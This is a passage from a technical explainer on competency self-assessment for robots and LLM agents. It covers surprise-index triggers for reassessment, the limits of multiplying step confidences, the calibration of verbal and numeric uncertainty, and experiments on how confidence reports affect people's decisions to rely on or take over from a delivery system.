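4. If that result doesn't cross the trigger, the software carries on and the last report stands.
5. If it does, the software simulates the rest of the run from the current state, replaces the stored predictions, recomputes its confidence relative to $z^*$ and reports the new figure.

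Steps 2 and 3 implement the model-validity factor from the previous section, and step 5 reuses the expected-outcome factor. The algorithm needs both because a truck far ahead of schedule is as surprising as one far behind, and only the new simulations show whether the change helps or harms the delivery.

### The surprise index

The surprise index is the total probability of all outcomes less likely than the one observed, so a low index means a big surprise. *An Approximation of Surprise Index as a Measure of Confidence* (Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel, 2015) credits the index to Habbema. Suppose the model gives the truck four possible positions after ten minutes, and the trigger is 0.1.

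| Observed position | Predicted probability | Surprise index | Reassess? | Index if the observed position also counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.60 | 0.25 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.40 | No | 1.00 |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15 | No | 0.40 |
| Third | 0.10 | 0.05 | Yes | 0.15 |
| Fourth | 0.05 | 0 | Yes | 0.05 |

The definition leaves out the observed event, which changes the decision for the third position. If the model is right, the truck will be in the third or fourth position 15 per cent of the time, and the software will reassess needlessly each time. Counting the observed position would cut this rate to 5 per cent.

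Leaving out the observed outcome also makes every outcome look as surprising as possible when all are equally likely. In Zagorecki and colleagues' example of five tosses of a fair coin, no sequence is less likely than any other, so every sequence has an index of 0, the most surprising value. If the model gave the gang an equal chance of being at each of five junctions, the software would likewise reassess wherever the gang appeared. With a short list of outcomes, a designer would do better to count the observed outcome and any that are equally likely.

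Conlon and colleagues avoided the problem in their robot experiments by predicting each coordinate of the position as a bell curve. Any exact value on such a curve has a probability of zero, so the index is the combined area of the two tails at least as far from the prediction as the observation. With a standard deviation of 1 metre, a trigger of 0.05 corresponds to a position about 2 metres from the prediction, and a trigger of 0.5 to about 0.7 metres.

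### Simulated and live tests

Conlon and colleagues first checked whether the index responds when the robot runs into trouble. The robot drove over rough ground that its model included, over rough ground that its model left out, or towards an obstacle that was also missing from the model. In simulation, the rough ground was a patch that slowed the robot, and in the laboratory it was a set of sandbags. The table gives the average index over 20 runs per condition.

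| Condition | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rough ground, included in the model | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Rough ground, missing from the model | 0.16 | 0.60 |
| Path unexpectedly blocked | 0.08 | 0.26 |

The order was the same in both settings, though the sandbags disturbed the real robot's predictions much less than the patch did in simulation. The first row shows that the index measures errors in the model rather than difficulty, since the ground was just as rough as in the second row.

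Conlon and colleagues then tried seven trigger values on a simulated route with a rough patch followed by a wall. The values ranged from 0, which allows only the assessment before departure, to 1, which leads to a reassessment at practically every step. Higher triggers went with smaller errors in the reported confidence (a correlation of −0.75) and a larger share of the task spent on computing (0.86). The researchers judged values close to zero a good compromise. The error is the gap between the latest report and what a reassessment at that moment would have produced, so it measures how far the reports lagged behind constant reassessment. The researchers did not compare either figure with how often the robot succeeded.

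The reassessments were useful because the robot could identify the unexpected hazards. Its simulated sensor recognized both, and in the laboratory the obstacles carried machine-readable tags, so the software could add them to its model before simulating again. A slow puncture in a truck's tire would be harder to identify. Suppose the truck now takes ten minutes per junction instead of five, with eight junctions to go. A reassessment starts from the truck's true position, so it accounts for the delay so far, but it still forecasts 40 more minutes when the truck needs 80. The truck will fall behind again and trigger another reassessment. A dispatcher who sees repeated reassessments should doubt the model as well as the latest forecast.

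In the ten runs of the human-in-the-loop demonstration, a cardboard box blocked the real robot's path. The robot stopped, and the growing gap between its predicted and actual positions triggered a reassessment (the trigger was set at 0.05). The robot then reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box by remote control and handed control back. The robot reassessed, reported "very good confidence", and finished the route by itself.

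The demonstration shows that the parts work together on a real robot. But the supervisor was Conlon, who knew how the algorithm worked and had no competing tasks. There was also no comparison with a supervisor who lacked the reports. The demonstration therefore didn't test whether the reports help ordinary users take over at the right time, which Conlon and colleagues say requires a full study with participants.

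### When confidence rises

The second report in the demonstration, that confidence has recovered, matters as much as the first because it gives the user grounds to hand control back. A system that reported only drops in confidence would leave the user steering for longer than necessary.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2023), in *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents*, tested a simulated delivery vehicle in conditions that worsened and improved during the task. In one set of 100 runs, craters and dust appeared partway through and later vanished. In another set, they were there from the start, vanished and then returned. The vehicle's reported confidence fell when they appeared and rose when they vanished.

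In a separate test, the vehicle used its own confidence to choose among three destinations, with 100 attempts per condition. When the obstacles stayed put, assessing confidence once at the start led to as many deliveries as event-triggered assessment. When the obstacles moved without the vehicle's knowledge, event-triggered assessment led to significantly more deliveries.

This vehicle monitored the number of obstacles in view, while the later robot monitored its own position. The choice affects how early a warning comes. The vehicle can reassess its confidence when an unexpected crater appears ten squares ahead, but a robot that monitors only its position can't do so until it has slowed or stopped. For the truck, a gang sighting would be a better trigger than a late arrival at a junction.

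### Why confidence in each step is not confidence in the task

Software agents built on language models often have no explicit model of the world to simulate. An agent that rebooks flights cannot run the airline's systems and the customer's replies in advance, so it has no stored predictions to compare with what happens. It can, however, state its confidence in each step, and it is tempting to multiply these figures. If each of 20 steps succeeds with a probability of 98 per cent and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is

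$$0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$$

With 50 steps it is 36 per cent. High confidence at every step is thus compatible with a task that will probably fail.

The figure of 67 per cent relies on the steps being independent. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) give two coin-toss examples in which multiplying produces the wrong answer. Suppose each of two steps succeeds half the time, and the agent reports this correctly. Multiplying gives a 25 per cent chance that both succeed, but the true chance is 50 per cent if both need the same coin to land heads, and zero if one needs heads and the other tails. For 20 steps at 98 per cent each, the true chance that all succeed could be anywhere from 60 per cent, if no two failures occur in the same run, to 98 per cent, if they always occur together.

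An agent's failures often cluster, because misreading a request at the start may cause errors in many later steps. Multiplying the steps' individual chances of success then underestimates the chance that the whole task succeeds. The product is also too low if the agent can repair a failed step. It is too high if success at one step makes a later one harder, as when the agent books a cheap flight that leaves no usable connection. The product is exact only if each step's figure is its chance of success given that all earlier steps succeeded, and if any failed step means the task fails.

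Lin and colleagues measured the effect in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores. With the language model Qwen3.5-9B, 62 per cent of runs had no wrong step in the first 20, while multiplying the steps' average success rates gave 49 per cent. Over 50 steps, the figures were 27 and 14 per cent.

Those calculations used measured success rates. Agents often overstate their confidence, which biases the product upward instead. If an agent claims 98 per cent confidence in each step but succeeds 95 per cent of the time, its chance of completing 20 independent steps is 36 per cent, not the 67 per cent its stated confidence implies. When Lin and colleagues had an agent answer chains of four questions, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success was 0.16 to 0.20 for single answers. It was 0.36 to 0.53 for whole chains, whose confidence was calculated by multiplying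 the confidence stated for each answer.

An alternative that allows for recovery, which Lin and colleagues credit to Tran-Truong and Le, treats the agent as moving between a few recognizable conditions until it succeeds or fails. Suppose past runs show that an agent on track finishes at the next step with probability 0.10, goes off track with probability 0.05 and otherwise stays on track. Off track, it recovers with probability 0.10, fails for good with probability 0.10 and otherwise stays there. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the chances of eventual success from the two conditions, then

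$$r_1 = 0.10 + 0.85\,r_1 + 0.05\,r_2, \qquad r_2 = 0.10\,r_1 + 0.80\,r_2$$

which gives $r_1 = 0.8$ and $r_2 = 0.4$. The user's picture should change from 80 to 40 per cent when the agent goes off track, and back again if it recovers. The difficulty lies in recognizing which condition the agent is in.

### Estimating confidence over a whole run

In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) compared three ways to score a complete run without multiplying stated confidences. The first uses the probabilities the language model assigned to the words of its actions. The second uses the model's answer when it is shown a transcript of the run and asked whether the run succeeded. The third repeats the task three times and measures how far the runs agree in their actions, final messages or outcomes. Bouchard and Chauhan tested five language models on four sets of tool-use tasks.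 The table uses the measure of discrimination from the previous section, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Extra work per task | Average discrimination | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| Self-assessment | One call to the model | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement in actions | Three more runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement in final messages | Three more runs and a text comparison | 0.603 | 0.832 |
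| Agreement in outcomes, judged by another model | Three more runs and three judgements | 0.686 | 0.868 |

These averages use the best variant of each method for each combination of model and task set, which favours methods with many variants. Agreement in actions had four variants and word probabilities had more than a dozen. Agreement in outcomes had only one, so its average of 0.686 is more impressive than it looks.

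The best way to estimate confidence depended on the task. One method asked the model whether it had succeeded and used the probability it gave to "True". Another measured agreement between runs. On a general benchmark of multi-step tool use, the "True" probability scored between 0.75 and 0.85 for all five models, while agreement scored about 0.71 to 0.77 for four of them. On airline customer service, agreement scored best for four of the five models, with a high of 0.868, while the "True" probability scored between 0.23 and 0.66. A score below 0.5 means that failed runs tended to receive more confidence than successful ones.

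Self-assessment reached 0.852 on telecom support but no more than 0.71 on retail tasks. Agreement in outcomes fell to 0.342 on telecom for GPT-4o mini, which succeeded in only 11 per cent of the tasks, so its repeated runs mostly agreed by failing together. Results for word probabilities depended heavily on how the scores from different steps were combined. For one model on telecom, the same score gave 0.725 with one rule and 0.228 with another. The uncertainty is often 0.10 or more either way, and the airline set had only 50 tasks, so small differences between the leading methods mean little. The large differences between task sets are still a good reason to test a method on the intended work before relying on it.

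Bouchard and Chauhan computed all these scores after the run had ended, which is too late for a user deciding whether to step in. Repeating a run also requires a safe copy of the environment, because an agent can't refund the same customer four times to compare the results. In one test on the airline tasks, Bouchard and Chauhan kept the conversation so far and resampled only the next action, which an agent could do partway through a run. Discrimination in this test was at most 0.588.

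### Confidence during an agent's run

Lin and colleagues asked agents at every step how likely the whole task was to succeed. They compared the answers with a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. The agents had up to 6 steps per question in HotpotQA, where questions require several searches, and up to 50 steps in ALFWorld. A positive gap in the table means overconfidence.

| Task and model | Gap early in the run | Gap late in the run | Discrimination, stated confidence | Discrimination, step count |
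|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | −10 points | +29 points | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | −12 points | +42 points | 0.53 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | +30 points | +83 points | 0.29 | 0.77 |

In ALFWorld, the step count predicted success much better than the agent's own estimate. Successful runs tend to finish early, so an agent still working at step 45 will probably fail, but the agents' estimates didn't reflect this. The ALFWorld agents used small models, but Google's much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro was also overconfident on HotpotQA, by 25 points early in a run and 61 points late, although few of its runs lasted long enough to count as late. Its stated confidence distinguished successes from failures better than the step count, which was useless there because nearly all its runs were short.

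Correcting the average calibration error doesn't fix overconfidence late in a task. For Qwen2.5-32B on HotpotQA, a standard recalibration cut the overall error from 0.125 to 0.028 but left the late overconfidence almost unchanged. A user who saw only the overall figure would put the most trust in the confidence estimates late in the task, when they were least accurate.

Confidence in single actions was not a useful warning either. In ALFWorld runs with an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama. Stated confidence in the action at that step was about 85 per cent for both models, but only 10 per cent of those Qwen runs and 8 per cent of those Llama runs went on to succeed.

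Training can improve an agent's confidence estimates. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training in which an agent attempts each task several times and is rewarded when its confidence at each step matches the eventual result. In ALFWorld, this cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without reducing the success rate. From its first step, the trained agent could recognize which tasks it would fail, but it was worse at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. The first ability helps a user decide whether to delegate a task, but stepping in at the right moment depends on the second, for which the evidence is still weak.

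### Choosing the trigger

Any of these estimates needs a rule for when to interrupt the user. A sensitive trigger causes false alarms that use up the user's attention, while an insensitive one misses changes and leaves the user misinformed. Suppose software checks each of a dispatcher's 20 trucks at 12 junctions a day, for a total of 240 checks. The model predicts each truck's position as an accurate bell curve, and a fault puts a truck two standard deviations from its predicted position.

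| Trigger | False alarms per day if nothing is wrong | Chance that one check misses the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.4 | 72% |
| 0.05 | 12 | 48% |
| 0.10 | 24 | 36% |
| 0.25 | 60 | 20% |

If each false alarm takes two minutes to handle, the dispatcher loses 24 minutes a day at a trigger of 0.05 and two hours at 0.25. The right value depends on how much harm a missed change would do. Conlon and colleagues suggest a sensitive trigger for a rover on Mars and a less sensitive one for a food delivery robot, which would otherwise lose time to needless reassessments.

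A designer can ease the conflict by separating reassessment from notification. The published algorithm reports every reassessment. The truck could instead reassess on a sensitive trigger but interrupt the dispatcher only if the new forecast would change the decision. If the dispatcher would recall a truck whose chance of arrival is below 60 per cent, the truck would report a fall from 70 to 50 but not one from 90 to 80. False triggers would then mostly waste computing time.

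Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely, a problem Lin and colleagues raise for agents monitored at every step. If a test has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate at each check and the checks are independent, 46 per cent of 12-check runs will have at least one false alarm. Lin and colleagues point to statistical methods that accumulate evidence and remain valid however often the checks are made. Suppose a sound truck is late at 10 per cent of junctions and a faulty one at 40 per cent. The software starts a score at 1, multiplies it by 4 (0.4/0.1) after each late arrival and by 0.67 (0.6/0.9) after each punctual one, and raises the alarm at 20. A sound truck's score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the run. From a score of 1, two late arrivals in a row bring it to 16, and a third brings it to 64. This method catches a slow decline with few false alarms, but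 a blocked road would still need a trigger that responds at once. Nobody has yet worked out a version for language-model agents, whose own actions produce the evidence.

Lin and colleagues base the decision to interrupt on how much better the expected result would be if the user stepped in now than if the agent carried on. The risk of failure alone isn't enough to decide this. An agent that may be about to open the wrong file and one that may be about to email the wrong person can have the same chance of failing, but only the first mistake is easy to undo. The trigger should therefore be more sensitive just before an irreversible step, such as passing the last junction where the truck can turn back.

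## Reporting confidence to the user

A well-timed alert helps the dispatcher only if its contents are relevant to the decision. The designer has to choose what to report, whether it covers the whole run or parts of it, whether to use numbers, words or colours, and when to show it. These choices affect how people use a forecast, and some make people more willing to follow a system without improving their decisions.

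### What to report

Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed a model of transparency that sorts what an interface can show into three levels. In *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams*, Norton, Admoni and colleagues compare the model with Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving a situation, understanding it and projecting what will happen next.

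| Level | What the interface shows | On the delivery run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current goals and actions | Heading for the customer by the river road |
| 2 | The reasoning behind them | The river road is the shortest route that avoids the gang's last known position |
| 3 | The projected outcome | Arrival in 40 minutes |
| 3, with uncertainty | The projected outcome and how sure the system is | A 70 per cent chance of arrival within 60 minutes |

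Designers have built interfaces that add these levels one at a time. When deciding whether to launch, the dispatcher mainly needs the last row. "Arrival in 40 minutes" reads the same whether the chance of success is 70 or 99 per cent, and levels 1 and 2 can describe a sensible plan for a run that will probably fail. Level 1 becomes more useful once the truck is on the road, because it lets the dispatcher notice if the truck leaves the route.

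Norton and colleagues list three ways a robot can assess its own ability. It can estimate its chance or extent of success, give measurements that correlate with success (nine of twelve sensors working, for example), or explain what causes the expected result. They also point out that a system can explain its limits without showing whether it will be useful in the current situation. An explanation should therefore accompany the estimate rather than replace it.

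The estimate has two parts, the chance of meeting the standard and the margin by which the run is likely to meet or miss it. A 70 per cent chance of arriving in time is fairly good news if the other 30 per cent of runs arrive five minutes late, but not if they end in theft. A single confidence score combines the two, so the dispatcher can't work out either one from it.

The reason a forecast is uncertain matters because it can suggest what to do. With the earlier values of 600 points for an arrival and −1,300 for a theft, a launch with a 70 per cent chance of arrival and a 30 per cent chance of theft gains an average of 30 points. Suppose the forecast is uncertain because the sensors on the river road are silent. There is a 1 in 3 chance that the gang is there and has smashed them, in which case the truck has a 20 per cent chance of arriving. Otherwise its chance is 95 per cent. A dispatcher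 who knows this can telephone the repair crew to find out, and send the truck only if the gang is elsewhere. This gains an average of 337 points, or 237 after subtracting 100 for a five-minute wait. If the uncertainty came from the gang's unpredictable movements instead, the forecast would be the same but telephoning the crew would not help.

### Experiments with robots that report their confidence

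Israelsen and Ahmed summarize an experiment from Israelsen's 2019 dissertation that used the delivery problem. In it, 255 paid online participants decided whether to send the truck in 40 different situations. Some saw a rating of the expected outcome, a rating of the planner's quality or both. These ratings had a strong positive effect on the total delivery score, a weaker positive effect on reported trust and a negligible effect on decision time. The summary gives no effect sizes. The test also favoured the ratings, because participants made only one kind of decision and the ratings were directly relevant to it.

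Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, gave users more control by letting them switch between manual and automatic driving at any time, or abort the mission. They recruited 155 people online to get a simulated robot across a grid to a goal. The map showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the areas it had already explored. Obstacles blocked the way. Debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself, and a crater ended the task in failure whoever was driving.

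Before some of the tasks, participants saw a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". There were five possible ratings, from "very bad" to "very good". The experiment varied both the reports and the robot's driving:

| What varied | Versions | Who saw what |
|---|---|---|
| Report | Absent; informed, meaning computed from 100 simulations of the task; or random, meaning one of the five ratings picked by chance | Every participant did some tasks with no report and others with either informed or random reports |
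| Automatic driving | Good, or poor because the robot picked half its moves at random | Every participant had one kind after a training round with a good driver |

Nobody told the participants which kind of report or driver they had. They started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for a failure, 3 for an abort and 0.1 for each manual move. A participant who let the robot drive kept all 5 points if it succeeded and none if it failed. Aborting left 2 points, so it was better than letting the robot drive when the robot's chance of success was below 40 per cent. Driving by hand for 30 moves also left 2 points, so aborting was often sensible.

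| Comparison | Result | Published effect size or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Good against poor driving: how tasks ended | Fewer failures | Cramér's V = 0.35 |
| Informed against absent reports: how tasks ended | Fewer failures, more aborts | Cramér's V = 0.22 |
| Good against poor driving: trust in the robot's reliability and capability | Higher | Cohen's d = 1.0 and 1.13 |
| Informed against absent reports: trust in its capability | No significant difference | p = 0.06 |
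| Informed against absent reports: trust in its reliability | No significant difference | p = 0.25 |

Cramér's V runs from 0 to 1 and measures how strongly two sets of categories are linked. The value of 0.22 here covers successes, failures and aborts together, so it is not the size of the reduction in failures. It may also be too high, because the published test statistic, 19.8 for 904 tasks, gives a V of about 0.15. The test treated every task as independent although each participant did several, which tends to make a result look more certain than it is.

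Fewer failures don't necessarily mean that people made better decisions, because some of the tasks they aborted might have succeeded. If the reports turned 10 failures into aborts, participants gained 20 points. But if the reports also led them to abort 7 tasks that the robot would have completed alone, they lost 21 points on those. Conlon and colleagues don't report how many aborts were mistaken.

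The informed reports had little effect on how much people said they trusted the robot. The test statistics imply a difference of about a tenth of a standard deviation at most, whereas good driving raised trust by at least one standard deviation. People apparently judged the robot by how it drove. Conlon and colleagues suggest that the questionnaire, which covered reliability and capability, may not have captured trust in the robot's ability to assess its own limits. This is plausible, and if it is right, a company that only asked dispatchers how much they trusted the truck could miss the benefit of a good report.

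Participants left more of the driving to the robot after a favorable report than after an unfavorable one. Conlon and colleagues measured this by subtracting the participant's moves from the robot's and dividing by the total, so 30 robot moves and 10 manual ones give 0.5. But participants tended to follow reports whether or not they were accurate. They each saw only a handful, so they had little chance to discover that a robot's ratings were random. This tendency to follow inaccurate reports is probably the most important result for a designer, because it means that a confident report from a badly calibrated truck would influence a new dispatcher too.

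Even the informed reports may have been wrong for some robots. Conlon and colleagues describe the 100 simulations as following the good driving policy. If they used the same simulations for the poor drivers, those robots' reports were too optimistic, and the experiment may understate the benefit of accurate reports.

The group's second paper from 2022, *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’*, reports better performance, better-informed choices between manual and automatic control, and increased trust. The project page *Evaluating the impacts of a priori robot competency assessments on human decision-making* lists both papers as products of the same work, so the second isn't an independent replication. The group has since moved to real robots. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission* describes a study in which 21 people worked with a ground robot while also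 doing other tasks. The robot predicted its competence beforehand and updated the prediction on the way. The description gives no results yet. Conlon, Sawicki and colleagues (2025) took the work to the Mars Desert Research Station in *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration*.

### The whole task, a step or a single claim

The truck's software could give one confidence figure for the whole run, one for each stretch of road, or a mark beside every doubtful sensor reading. Finer detail shows the dispatcher where the problem is, but takes longer to read. The dispatcher also has to combine the parts into an estimate for the whole run, which is difficult when failures depend on each other.

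Early research on AI advice mostly used one expression of confidence for a whole answer. In 2020, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people match their trust to a model's accuracy from case to case, but that this was not enough to improve their decisions. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when those answers began "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal statement that there was some uncertainty worked less well.

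A language model's answer can contain several claims, some much more doubtful than others, so Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show uncertainty in more detail. They analysed answers from 192 people in the United States who had a degree and no medical job. Each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of answers that GPT-4o mini had written in advance. Four of the answers were right and four were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answer or search the web before deciding. There were four groups of 48:

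- One group saw no uncertainty.
- The output-level group saw a bar with the model's stated uncertainty about the whole answer.
- The relation-level group saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own uncertainty.
- The token-level group saw the answer with words shaded red, and darker shading meant that the model had given the word a lower probability.

Asterisks in the table mark significant differences from the group with no display.

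| Measure | No display | Whole answer | Reasoning steps | Single words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 66.9% | 73.0%* |
| Reported relying on the AI | 67.5% | 64.7% | 74.3%* | 63.5% |
| Confidence in own answer (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.09* | 3.96* | 4.16 |
| Answered correctly | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.6% | 64.8% |

Marking single words increased agreement with the AI (odds ratio 1.62). The diagram of reasoning steps increased reported reliance on the AI (1.87) and reduced outside checking. Participants clicked a link in 32 per cent of trials with the diagram, compared with 56 per cent without any display (odds ratio 0.42). They searched the web in 25 per cent of trials with the diagram and 34 per cent without any display. The published odds ratio for searches is 0.81, which implies a smaller drop than those percentages do. The bar and the diagram lowered participants' confidence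 in their own answers by 0.23 and 0.40 standard deviations respectively. No display significantly changed accuracy.

The word-level result shows how a display can make people agree with a system more often without improving their decisions. Participants agreed with 83 per cent of the right answers and 52 per cent of the wrong ones when they saw no display, and with 89 and 57 per cent when words were marked. A table in the same paper gives slightly different figures with the same pattern. For every 100 right and 100 wrong answers, marking words led people to accept about six more of each, so the gains and losses cancelled out.

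Suppose the software recommends 200 launches, half of which would succeed, and a new display leads the dispatcher to accept six more good launches and six more bad ones. The good ones add 3,600 points and the bad ones lose 7,800, because a theft loses more points than a delivery earns. The dispatcher might well like the display and trust the truck more, but the company would be 4,200 points worse off.

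The effect of the diagram is harder to judge. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used it as a substitute for checking elsewhere, and one participant saw no need to verify because the tool had summarized the key information. Yet accuracy didn't fall significantly, so the skipped checks had probably not been helping much. The questions were hard enough that checking often failed. One participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got half the answers right. A display that discouraged checking could do real harm in a task where a quick check, such as a call to the repair crew, does catch errors.

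Two features of the study limit how far its results generalize. First, the displays differed in more than their level of detail. The bar used the model's own estimate, the shading used word probabilities, and the diagram also reorganized the answer into arguments. Villavicencio and colleagues argue that each level needs its own method in practice, but the study can't show whether people reacted to the uncertainty or to the layout. Second, they deliberately left the estimates uncalibrated, to match what current systems would show. If the model's confidence is as high for wrong answers as for right ones, displaying its uncertainty can't help people tell them apart. Well-calibrated marks on individual claims might do better.

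Some participants found the shaded words a useful guide to what needed checking, but others called them "visual noise". Their comments suggest using detail sparingly. The truck's report could start with one figure for the run and name only the stretch of road that accounts for most of the risk, with the rest available on request.

### Words, numbers and colours

Words such as "possible" are quick to read, but people attach different probabilities to them. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, report that people use "possible", and interpret it, to mean anything from 17 to 89 per cent, with an average of 42. The interpretation also depends on the event. In one study they describe, people took "possible" to mean a higher probability for deafness than for insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. A dispatcher might similarly assume a higher probability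 when software reports that a theft is possible than when it reports that a delay is possible, even if the software uses the word for the same probability in both cases.

When a language model chooses the words, the way it uses them adds another source of error. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined earlier studies of what people mean by 115 expressions, averaging 336 ratings per expression. They then had GPT-4o use such expressions in answering science questions, and calculated the probability for each expression that best predicted whether the answers were right.

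| Expression | What people take it to mean | Value that best fits GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 92% | 68% |
| "Very likely" | 85% | 36% |
| "Likely" | 66% | 0% |
| "I think" | 63% | 71% |

On these questions, a user who took GPT-4o's "very likely" at face value would be badly misled, and would do better to believe an answer that began "I think". The values in the right-hand column were calculated from GPT-4o's answers to one set of questions, not by asking it what the words mean. The zero for "likely" also suggests that the calculation had few examples of some expressions, so the exact values are unreliable. But the mismatch appears outside this table too. When Duan and colleagues used the human meanings to predict which of GPT-4o's answers to school mathematics problems were right, the predictions were worse than guessing.

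Such a mismatch would be easy to correct if each model used its words consistently, because a designer could translate them. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 sets of questions. They asked a model the same question repeatedly and counted how often the new answers contradicted the original sentence. They took fewer contradictions to mean greater confidence, and averaged over all sentences containing "probably" to get the confidence level for that word. For GPT-5, a level estimated on one kind of question was wrong by an average of 11 percentage points on further questions of the same kind, and by 26 points on other kinds. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more consistent, with average errors of 8 and 12 points, but its expressions all had similar confidence levels, so they did little to distinguish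 a confident answer from a doubtful one.

Telling a model to hedge when it is uncertain helps somewhat. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small program on human ratings to convert hedged sentences into probabilities. They used it to compare a model's normal wording with its wording under that instruction, and with percentages it stated directly. The table gives their results for GPT-5 mini on three sets of factual questions. Lower calibration error and higher discrimination are better, and a discrimination of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

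| Form | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| Normal wording | 0.48, 0.25, 0.29 | 0.76, 0.54, 0.57 |
| Told to hedge if uncertain | 0.34, 0.21, 0.23 | 0.81, 0.60, 0.67 |
| Stated percentage | 0.29, 0.32, 0.33 | 0.81, 0.74, 0.79 |

Telling the model to hedge improved both measures on all three sets. The percentages were less well calibrated than the hedges on two of the sets, so an exact-looking number can still misstate how likely an answer is to be right. But the percentages separated right answers from wrong ones at least as well as the hedges did, which matters more because poor calibration is easier to fix.

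The human ratings in this study show how hard it is to agree on what a hedge means. Tao and colleagues collected 50,000 ratings and kept only about a quarter of them, those close to the typical rating for the confidence level each sentence was meant to express. Careless raters account for some of the discarded ratings, but probably not all.

Numbers have drawbacks too. Ulmer and colleagues report that listeners tend to prefer numbers and speakers tend to prefer words, though this varies with the setting. They also report that people who are less comfortable with numbers may misread them. An unrounded number such as "a 71.3 per cent chance" also implies that the software's estimate is accurate to within a percentage point, which is false if its model of the gang is a rough guess. "About 70 in 100" reflects the estimate's precision better.

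Colours and ratings such as "good" have the same weakness as words, and they also create artificial boundaries. On the scale that Conlon and colleagues used, "good" covers confidence scores from 0.25 to 0.75, so a score of 0.74 gets the same rating as 0.26 but a different one from 0.76. A shared rating can also hide large differences in risk. The reliable and long-shot systems compared earlier both score 0.33 on Israelsen and colleagues' measure, so both would report "good confidence".

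A designer who wants to express confidence in words can have the software calculate the probability and take the matching word from a fixed list that the user can see, with entries such as "likely (60 to 80 in 100)". The number should stay next to the word. A language model may write the rest of the sentence, but it shouldn't choose the word for the probability.

### When to report

Norton and colleagues distinguish assessments made before, during and after a task. Reports made before launch are the best tested, because both the 2019 and 2022 experiments used them. Conlon and colleagues warn that these reports can quickly go out of date in longer or more complex tasks, which could lead people to push a robot beyond its limits. The truck's report should therefore include the time of the forecast. Updates on the road, like those in the group's 2024 demonstration, are useful only if they arrive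 in time to change a decision.

A report after the run comes too late for that run's decision, but the dispatcher can use it to learn how far to believe the next forecast. The participants who followed random ratings had no summary of how earlier ratings had turned out. A line such as "of the last 50 runs with a forecast of about 70 in 100, 36 arrived in time" would have shown them fairly soon that the ratings were random. No experiment described here has tested such a summary, but it would take little extra work, since the company needs the same records to check calibration.

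### A report for the delivery truck

For the run with the silent sensors, the dispatcher might see the following before deciding:

> A run meets the standard if the doughnuts are delivered within 60 minutes. As of 11:35, the chance of that is about 70 in 100, and the other 30 runs end in theft. The main reason for doubt is that the river road sensors have sent nothing since 11:20. The chance is about 95 in 100 if the gang is not there and about 20 in 100 if it is. Of the last 50 runs with a similar forecast, 36 met the standard.

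The first line states the standard because the user can't interpret the chance of meeting it otherwise. A dispatcher who needs the doughnuts there in 30 minutes can see at once that the forecast uses a different standard. The second line gives the chance and the consequences of failure separately, rather than combining them in one score. The third gives the dispatcher an action to take and shows how much the forecast depends on one unknown fact. There is no colour, no diagram of the reasoning and no confidence figure for each junction.

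The evidence for these choices is uneven. Experiments support giving the user an informed forecast for the whole task before they decide, and research on verbal probability strongly supports including a number. The case for adding the reason rests on calculations like the one for the repair crew, because neither robot experiment compared forecasts with and without reasons. The granularity study does not support marking every doubtful detail, at least while the marks are poorly calibrated.

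Norton and colleagues treat the user's understanding as a separate stage from the robot's communication, with its own measures. The company could ask dispatchers how many of the next ten such runs they expect to lose; anyone who answers "none" has not understood the report. The company could also show dispatchers some deliberately wrong forecasts in a simulator, as the 2022 experiment did with random ratings, and count how many bad launches they approve.

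## Measuring whether the user relies on the system appropriately

A dispatcher who understands a forecast can still act on it badly, by relying on a truck that will probably fail or by taking over from one that would have succeeded without help. To measure how often this happens, the company needs a standard for when relying on the truck is the better choice.

### When relying is the better choice

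Suppose the company has added remote steering, so the dispatcher can drive a truck from the office instead of leaving it to the software. A successful delivery is worth $V$ and a failure costs $L$. The software succeeds with probability $p$ and the dispatcher with probability $q$, and driving by hand takes effort worth $c$. The average results are

$$\text{rely: } pV - (1-p)L, \qquad \text{drive: } qV - (1-q)L - c$$

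Relying is therefore better when

$$p > q - \frac{c}{V + L}$$

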